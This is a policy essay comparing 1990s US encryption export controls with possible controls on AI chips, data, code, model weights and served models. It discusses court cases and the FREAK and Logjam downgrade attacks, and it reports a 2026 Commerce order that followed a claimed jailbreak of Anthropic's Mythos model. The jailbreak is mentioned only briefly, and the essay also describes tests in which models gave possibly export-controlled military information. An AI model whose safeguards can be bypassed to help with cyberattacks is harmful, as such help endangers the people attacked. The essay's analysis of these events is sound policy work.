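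The majority stressed that its decision was narrow. It did not hold that all software is expressive, and it expressed no opinion on object code, the strings of ones and zeros that a computer runs directly. The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, accepted that academics sometimes use code to communicate but argued that most people who export it want to encrypt things. In his view, the rules regulated conduct, and Bernstein could challenge only the way officials had applied them to him. One judge in the majority acknowledged that Nelson's view had some merit and suggested that the Supreme Court should review the case.

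The 1999 panel opinion in Bernstein's case has bound no court since it was withdrawn, though people often cite it as if it settled the matter. The Department of Justice's *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999) announced a request for a rehearing in June. The full court's judges voted to grant one, and on 30 September Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, withdrew the panel's opinion. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place, and the court sent the case back to Judge Patel. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Patel ruled against him in July 2003 because he no longer had standing, the legal right to bring the claim. Patel's own rulings in the case bind only the parties.

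Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, won a smaller but more durable victory. Officials had told him he could freely export a printed chapter of his textbook on computers and the law, but might need a licence for the electronic version. The trial judge sided with the government and called encryption code "inherently functional". In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley*. Judge Martin (2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

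The Sixth Circuit's ruling in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. Courts elsewhere may follow it, and an index of later cases that cite it includes *Green v. Department of Justice*, a dispute over technology that gets around copyright locks. The judges did not strike down the export rules. They wrote that national security can outweigh an interest in speech, that the government must prove the harm is real and that the rule would reduce it, and that the lower court should apply this test to the amended rules. Neither appeal settled whether the United States may require a licence to publish encryption code.

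### Foreign products

A licence requirement is much less effective if buyers can get the same thing elsewhere. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. Britain led with 139 and Germany had 104. At least 167, about a fifth, used ciphers stronger than DES.

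An industry campaign group that opposed the controls paid for part of the survey. A count of products also does not measure how many people used them or whether they worked as advertised. Schneier (1999), in *International Cryptography*, complains that officials first denied that foreign products existed and then, after studies had found hundreds, called them all inferior. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products to be of comparable quality on average.

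A more cautious 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found that American software still dominated world markets, that some foreign products were weaker than their labels suggested, and that every major producing country controlled exports to some extent. But it also found that customers could not tell real strength from claimed strength, which helped foreign sellers, and that U.S. controls might have discouraged American companies from improving security.

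The critics' favourite example was the German company Brokat, which sold banks stronger encryption than exported American browsers offered. A government advisory committee reported in 1998 that within four years Brokat had grown to 250 employees and taken half the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, so American companies had lost much more than encryption sales.

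### Why the government gave way

Congress had asked the National Research Council for an independent study of cryptography policy, and many opponents of the controls expected the study to support the administration. Thirteen of its 16 experts received security clearances, and several were former officials. But *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. It recommended making DES products easy to export and relaxing the controls gradually, without abolishing them.

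The administration moved more slowly than that. The account of the main steps below is based on Diffie and Landau and on the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| Late 1996 | The Commerce Department takes over most encryption. For two years companies may export 56-bit products if they promise to develop "key recovery", a successor to key escrow |
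| September 1998 | Companies may export 56-bit products without that promise, and stronger ones to some users, such as insurers |
| January 2000 | Companies may export retail products with keys of any length after one technical review. Anyone may post open-source code online after notifying the government |
| July 2000 | Companies no longer need a licence for the European Union and several other close partners |

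The 1998 step came two months after the Electronic Frontier Foundation broke a DES key in 56 hours. By then, customers around the world wanted 128-bit encryption, which cost no more to build or run.

Several pressures led the government to relax the controls. The internet created a large commercial demand for encryption, and companies lobbied Congress for a law to end the controls. By 1999 a bill had passed all five House committees with jurisdiction over it. By announcing new rules that September, the administration kept the discretion that a statute would have taken away. Vice President Al Gore was also running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying commercial software, but manufacturers, discouraged by the export rules, would not add strong encryption to it.

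Open-source software also weakened the controls, because anyone may read and change it. An American could export an operating system without encryption, and foreign programmers could then add the encryption themselves. No single company controlled such a program, so officials had nobody to deny a licence to.

The United States was also losing its allies' support. In December 1998 it persuaded the 33 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, to control mass-market encryption products with keys longer than 64 bits, but each member could decide how to apply the agreement. A report to the European Parliament in 1999 described Echelon, an American-led network that intercepted commercial communications. Many Europeans concluded that the United States wanted weak encryption abroad so that it could spy on their companies, and in June 2000 the EU largely freed trade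 in encryption among its members and close partners.

Some controls remained. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists a technical review before sale, reports after export, and licences for strong encryption sold to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern. After the attacks of September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new limits on encryption, found no support and dropped the idea within weeks.

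### How much the controls delayed

According to the National Research Council, the controls aimed to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government follow and influence what companies were developing. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would gradually lose access to foreign communications anyway. Judged by those aims, the policy's defeat in 2000 does not prove that it failed. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the policy, judge that it succeeded for 40 of its 50 years.

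The clearest evidence of delay comes from web browsers. From the mid-1990s Netscape offered a version with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. For about five years, only the law kept foreign users from the strong version, which already existed and cost no more to run. Many Americans also used the weak version because they had to prove where they lived to download the strong one. Bernstein writes on the cr.yp.to blog that 95 percent of encrypted web connections in the late 1990s were limited to 512-bit RSA. He gives no source for the figure there and is not neutral, but it fits what is known about the browsers.

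It is harder to say how much the controls delayed encryption in general. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreigners adopted it much more slowly than he had feared because, outside governments, "there was no demand". Later events partly support him. Encrypted pages did not make up half of those loaded by Firefox users until early 2017, 17 years after the main controls ended. Diffie and Landau also blame the difficulty of building encryption into communication systems, and the expense of doing so before most other people have it. The controls probably delayed strong web encryption for ordinary users by about five years and made other products somewhat later and weaker, while lack of interest accounts for much of the remaining delay.

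The controls had the least effect on people with something serious to hide. A foreign spy or criminal could use PGP from 1991, and by 1999 could choose from at least 167 strong foreign products. The delay could still have helped the NSA, since many targets are careless and use whatever encryption comes with their computers. The value of what the agency intercepted as a result remains secret, so nobody outside the government can fully weigh the benefit.

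The economic damage is easy to exaggerate, since shoppers evidently did not wait for strong encryption before buying online. Bernstein points out that Amazon's revenue grew from about $16 million in 1996 to $1.64 billion in 1999, while most of its customers' connections used weak keys.

### The weak keys that outlasted the rules

Software companies had built the export limits into the protocol that protects web connections. When a browser contacts a website, the two agree on which ciphers to use, and from the 1990s the options included deliberately weak "export" ciphers. Nobody needed these after 2000, but many programmers and website operators never removed them.

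In March 2015, researchers from Microsoft, the French institute INRIA and the Spanish institute IMDEA disclosed a flaw called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the network, such as a public wireless connection, could exploit it.

1. The browser asks the website for normal, strong RSA encryption.
2. The attacker changes the request so that it asks for export encryption.
3. The website, which still supports the old option, sends a 512-bit public key.
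4. Because of a bug, the browser accepts the weak key although it never asked for one.
5. The attacker factors the 512-bit number and can then read or alter everything that passes between the two.

In 1999, a team needed several months and about 300 computers to factor one 512-bit number. By 2015, anyone could do it in less than half a day for about $100 of rented computing. Many websites kept the same weak key for days or longer, so an attacker needed to factor it only once. When the researchers disclosed FREAK, more than a third of websites with browser-trusted certificates, including the NSA's public website, would still supply an export key.

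Logjam, which a larger group disclosed in May 2015, attacked Diffie and Hellman's method of agreeing on keys. The attacker again made the website fall back to a 512-bit export option, but this time the fault was in the protocol, so even a browser without bugs was vulnerable. Breaking the method takes a long calculation that depends only on one large prime number, then a short one for each connection. Most of the vulnerable sites used the same prime, and the researchers did the long calculation for it in about a week. They could then break each connection in about a minute. About 8 percent of the million most popular websites were vulnerable.

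The weak options existed only because the US government had insisted on them, and the people at risk in 2015 included Americans, whom the rules had never been meant to restrict. The export rules were not the only cause, since FREAK also needed a programming error and the industry had had 15 years to delete the options. There was no public evidence in 2015 that criminals had used either flaw. Companies hurried to remove export ciphers from browsers and servers that spring. A year later another team disclosed DROWN, an attack that used 40-bit export ciphers in an even older protocol to decrypt modern connections. About a third of encrypted websites were vulnerable to it.

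## Where the comparison with cryptography holds and where it fails

People who doubt that controls can limit AI development often point to the cryptography rules that the United States largely gave up in 2000. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the lesson most people draw from those rules, that export controls work badly on software because copying it costs almost nothing. This lesson applies much better to some inputs to AI than to others. How well it applies also depends on whether a developer publishes its model's weights or keeps them on its own computers and sells access over the internet (a "served model" in the table).

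| Feature | Encryption software, 1990s | Chips | Data | Code | Published weights | Served models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the control covers | Exporting a program | Shipping goods and, since November 2026, some rentals | Copying or selling text and measurements | Posting files | Posting and downloading files | Using a running service |
| Cost to make | One programmer's time | Billions of dollars for a factory | Nothing for old web text, a lot for expert work | Modest | Millions of dollars or more | $205 million in chip rental for a 10^26 FLOP run |
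| Cost to copy | Almost nothing | As much as making another | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | No copying without theft, though distillation transfers some abilities |
| Suppliers | Hundreds | A handful | Millions | Very many | Anyone with a copy | A few companies |
| Foreign availability | High by 1999 | Low | High for web text | High | High | Three to ten months behind |
| Ease of detection | Very low | High for big clusters, low for small shipments | Very low | Very low | Very low | High for requests, low for who sends them |
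| Who loses | Software companies and ordinary users | Chipmakers, cloud companies and their customers | Small, law-abiding developers | Researchers and hosting platforms | Small developers and security teams | The developer and its customers, including allies |

### What the argument from cryptography assumes

The claim that AI controls will fail because cryptography controls failed needs four premises about the controlled item.

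1. People can copy it at almost no cost.
2. People outside the government's reach can get an equivalent from someone else.
3. A copy stays good enough for years, so a single leak defeats the control.
4. Officials cannot see who has it or uses it.

All four were true of encryption software by the late 1990s. They fit the inputs to AI unevenly.

| Premise | Chips | Data | Code | Published weights | Served models |
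|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies cost almost nothing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| An equivalent is available elsewhere | Only in small numbers | Yes for web text | Yes | Yes | Only after some months |
| A copy stays good enough for years | Partly | Mostly | Mostly | Depends on the aim | Customers have no copy |
| Officials cannot see who has it | Only for small numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

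Ciphers and models differ on the third premise. Someone who downloaded PGP in the mid-1990s got 128-bit encryption that no later computer could break by trying every key, so they never needed a stronger version. A model also keeps its abilities, but better models soon overtake it. If a government wants to keep one dangerous ability away from everyone, a single leak of the weights ends the control, as it would with a cipher. If the government wants to keep a rival behind the frontier, the leak helps the rival only until the next generation of models.

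The cryptography controls were also only a partial failure. They probably delayed strong encryption by about five years for ordinary web users, although they did not keep it from determined foreigners. So even an AI control just like them might delay casual users for years.

### Code, data and published weights

The comparison with cryptography holds best for code. Researchers publish training methods in papers, and a competent programmer can implement most of them, just as foreigners could implement a cipher from a printed page. But anyone with an ordinary computer and a cipher's code could send secret messages, while training code is useless without data and chips. Failing to control code therefore matters much less in AI than it did in cryptography.

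Text that has long been on the web is as hard to withdraw as PGP was. Unpublished data, such as new laboratory measurements or examples written by experts, is more like the cryptographic research that the NSA tried to review before publication. That review worked only when authors agreed to it, and a few dozen researchers made up most of the field. Biology has far more researchers, so a similar scheme there would have little chance unless its scope were narrow.

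Before a developer publishes a model's weights, they are a secret that cost millions of dollars to make and that few organisations could reproduce. One person could write PGP, but nobody can pretrain a frontier model alone, so a government has far fewer potential publishers to watch. After publication, anyone can copy the weights, and takedowns have not made popular models hard to find. PGP ran on a home computer, whereas the largest models need expensive hardware, which limits how many people can run them but not how many can keep a copy.

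### Chips

The comparison with cryptography is weakest for chips. Chips can't be downloaded like software, so smugglers have to move each one physically. Foreign buyers in 1999 could choose from 805 encryption products made outside the United States, whereas Huawei, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia, will supply less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia this year. Woodward and Rogoyski mention a precedent that fits chips better: COCOM, the Cold War committee through which Western countries jointly restricted sales of machines and blueprints to the Soviet bloc.

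Technical progress also affects limits on encryption and limits on chips in opposite ways. Faster computers made 40-bit encryption easier to break, so the export limit did more harm each year to the people who relied on that encryption, and pressure to lift it grew. More efficient training lets a country do more with the chips it already has, so a fixed chip limit becomes less effective each year at keeping a given capability out of reach.

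Some lessons from cryptography carry over. Software companies disliked making a version with weak encryption for foreigners and one with strong encryption for Americans, and Nvidia has had to redesign its chips for China several times. The Clipper chip failed largely because customers could get encryption without giving the government a key. Foreign customers may dislike location checks on AI chips for similar reasons, but a buyer who wants tens of thousands of the best chips has almost no other supplier.

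### Whether publishing weights is protected speech

Courts in the 1990s began to treat source code as speech, and a similar argument might block controls on AI. That argument would hardly help a company that wants to ship chips, but it would help someone who publishes training code, because that code resembles the encryption programs in the earlier cases. A dataset of articles and books is even closer to ordinary speech, although copyright limits who may publish it. Whether the argument would also cover model weights is disputed.

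In early 2024 a US government agency asked for comments on open-weight models. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and Mozilla led a reply signed by many academics and civil-society groups. Relying on the cases that protect source code, they warned that courts might find a First Amendment problem in export controls on publishing weights, which could "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue".

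Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that those cases do not extend to weights. Judges protected source code because programmers read it to exchange ideas. Weights are billions of numbers that even an expert cannot read, and people use them mainly to make a machine do something. This makes them more like object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The appeals judges in Daniel Bernstein's case expressed no opinion on object code.

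A supporter of open weights could reply that the weights convey a lot about how a model works. Rozenshtein answers with an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that does not make the padlock speech. Otherwise, robbing a bank would also be speech, because it teaches people how to rob one. This is a good answer to the claim that weights are speech simply because people can learn from them. It is less convincing when a researcher publishes a small model so that others can study its weights with analytical software, because the main purpose is then to communicate.

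Rozenshtein also allows for exceptions. The government could not ban the sale of a video game just because its object code is unreadable, and a control on weights might likewise violate the rights of people who want to use a model. He thinks this would rarely matter, because most people use models over the internet without needing the weights. The First Amendment would also apply to someone who published weights as a protest against regulation, but the government could still win if it had an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricted no more speech than necessary. Rozenshtein denies only that there is a general right to publish weights, so he is closer than he seems to the comment, which said only that courts might object to controls.

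A control on model weights could survive a court challenge even if the weights count as speech. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York held that the First Amendment covered a program for unlocking DVDs, but it still upheld an order against distributing the program.

A more recent ruling could make it harder to claim protection at all. The company Defense Distributed challenged a New Jersey law that made it a crime to give files for 3D-printing a gun to anyone without a manufacturer's licence. In February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, ruled against the company (Krause 2026, in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*). According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the judges accepted that code could be protected speech but found that the company had not offered enough facts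 to show that its own code was expressive.

In August, the company asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling. Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) argues that the Third Circuit rejected the approach of *Junger v. Daley*, the Sixth Circuit's encryption case from 2000. Under *Junger*, the First Amendment protects code that communicates ideas, and a court considers what the code does only when deciding whether the government may restrict it. The Third Circuit considers the code's function first and requires extra evidence of expression before the First Amendment applies. That order matters a lot for model weights because they do a great deal and nobody can read them.

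None of these cases concerned model weights. Courts have not yet decided whether requiring a licence to publish weights would unlawfully restrain speech, or what evidence of danger they would demand. A government would have to settle both questions before it could rely on stopping American developers from releasing weights, which is the stage when a control on weights is most likely to work.

### The June 2026 order on Mythos and Fable

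The closest recent parallel to the cryptography controls concerned served models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department informed Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), this included foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. *From PGP to Mythos* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) reports that Fable was on general release, while only about 150 vetted companies and government bodies had access to Mythos.

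The department used an "is informed" letter, which is quick and easy to issue but which it apparently never used to stop Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company had claimed to jailbreak Mythos, meaning it had got around the safeguards that stop the model from helping with dangerous tasks. The official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. According to other reports summarised by Franceschi-Bicchierai, the warning came from Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and officials were also alarmed that a South Korean telecoms company with access to Mythos might have ties to China. The company, widely reported to be SK Telecom, denied any connection.

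Anthropic disputed the danger, saying that the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor software flaws that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without a jailbreak. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Outsiders could not settle the disagreement because the government did not publish its evidence.

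Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. Companies can block most users in a country by checking where their connections come from, but that does not reveal the nationality of someone in Chicago. Netscape had an easier problem in the 1990s because it only had to check where people lived before letting them download the version of its browser with strong encryption.

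The government relaxed the order in two stages. On 26 June it let a list of trusted partners use Mythos, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). On 30 June it dropped the licence requirement for both models, which had lasted 18 days (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, and Fable returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards.

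### The disputed legal basis

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter cited two legal grounds. The 2018 export law lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the second ground some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using it to restrict all foreigners worldwide.

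It is less clear what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three possibilities.

- **The weights.** Export law covers them most naturally, because they are an identifiable piece of technology. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on them would affect foreign employees who handle them, not ordinary users.
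- **The model's answers.** These could count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to make or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks.
- **Access to the model.** This is the broadest possibility and the hardest to defend, because export law has not traditionally treated the use of software on an American server as an export.

Mayer Brown notes that BIS's old opinions to that effect were still on its website in June, and that the pending Remote Access Security Act suggests BIS lacked this power. BIS's November rule on rented chips at least ties its licence requirement to the chips, whereas BIS had no shipment of goods on which to base the June letter.

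A control on answers could be just as disruptive. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests of models from four leading American developers. Asked plain questions, without jailbreaks, every model gave information in at least one category that probably falls under the military export rules. The testers did not build anything to check that the information was accurate. Export law exempts published information, but an answer written for one customer is not necessarily published. A developer would have to decide in real time whether each answer is controlled and determine each customer's nationality. It cannot do this reliably, so it might have to block whole subjects or shut the model down, as Anthropic did.

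One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June. It employs developers in Canada and had been building Fable into its legal software. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports the company's argument that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. The department lifted the order a week later, which probably leaves the court little to decide. Bernstein's encryption case also ended without a final answer after the government relaxed its rules.

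Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) gives reasons why a legal challenge by Anthropic might have succeeded or failed. The government had acted without a formal test or agreed threshold for dangerous models, although an executive order ten days earlier had directed officials to develop one. But courts tend to defer to the government on national security. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also recently written that the government should have the power to block dangerous models. That might have embarrassed the company in court, but supporting a new law doesn't show that the government already has that power under existing law.

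### Switching off a service and recalling a file

The order cut off access to Fable within hours, which the government never managed to do with PGP. Customers had no copy of Fable to fall back on and could not get one from a mirror site or a printed book. The government could also reverse its decision, because Anthropic still had the model and could switch it back on, but nobody can undo the publication of weights.

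A company that serves a model can also change it for all users at once. When Fable returned with tighter safeguards, every customer got the new version. By contrast, the weak ciphers that export rules had put into web software remained in that software 15 years after the rules changed, because thousands of website operators each had to remove them. Users who have downloaded a model can decline an update or remove its safeguards.

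The order does not show that the government can keep a determined state from obtaining a served model's abilities. It lasted less than three weeks, and nobody has published evidence of whether it stopped any attacks. Woodward and Rogoyski note that hackers have used ordinary commercial accounts to access closed models. The government also could not take back answers that customers had already saved. A Moonshot employee, denying that his company had distilled Fable, said the model was released on 1 July, but it was available before 12 June and only returned on 1 July.

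Foreign alternatives limited what the order could achieve, but less than they did in cryptography. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the day after the letter, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 a month later. British and American government testers compared K3's hacking skills with those of the best closed models. K3 gained full control of the program on none of 41 recent browser flaws, while the best closed models did so on about 20. It completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less help from them.

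A foreign attacker without Fable or Mythos therefore could not switch to an equally good Chinese model that summer. But by September, an American developer judged Z.AI's newest open-weight model about as good at building cyber exploits as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. At that pace, a control on a served model might give defenders about five months, which is useful if they spend the time fixing their software.

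### A repeat of the 1990s or a new point of control

Franceschi-Bicchierai saw the order as part of a long series of export controls that stopped nobody, from PGP to the spyware rules of the 2010s. Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser also argue in Lawfare that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. Their view is easier to defend for AI in general than for a single model offered as a service, which the government did withdraw from everyone.

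Others thought the order revealed a real point of control. A sponsored post by the training company QA on the website of the professional body ISACA agrees that the government lost the fight over encryption and says nobody can put export controls on mathematics. But it argues that cloud delivery changes how a control works, because the government can have access withdrawn entirely. Reddie similarly distinguishes access to a capability from possession of the technology. This distinction explains the June episode better than the comparison with PGP, though it holds only while nobody publishes weights of similar quality.

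How often governments use this power may depend on how they treat foreign availability. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two approaches. Officials could restrict a model only if it lets an adversary do something that other models do not, or they could restrict any model with a dangerous ability. Encryption policy was similarly divided, since the munitions rules let officials ignore foreign products and the dual-use rules did not. Hoefer acknowledges a good argument for the second, stricter approach, that nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. This approach is also easier to administer, because officials do not need to track every competing model. But it would cover almost every frontier model and could repeat the mistake of restricting American products that foreigners can replace.

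In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran the Commerce Department's export controls, sees no good choice between strict controls and selling freely. He lists encryption, satellites, night-vision equipment and semiconductors as cases in which strict American controls encouraged foreign alternatives. But if the United States sold freely, he says, some of the technology would certainly reach China and Russia. He recommends that the United States innovate faster.

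Woodward and Rogoyski compare served models with satellite navigation. The United States could deny other countries its GPS signal, and that possibility was enough to make Europe, Russia and China spend tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Frontier AI is harder to duplicate, because the cost of the largest training runs keeps rising and the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power. About 70 percent of the national AI projects in one index have a foreign partner, usually an American one. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise most governments to keep lawfully obtained copies of open-weight models, and enough chips to run them, in case a foreign government cuts off the served models they use.
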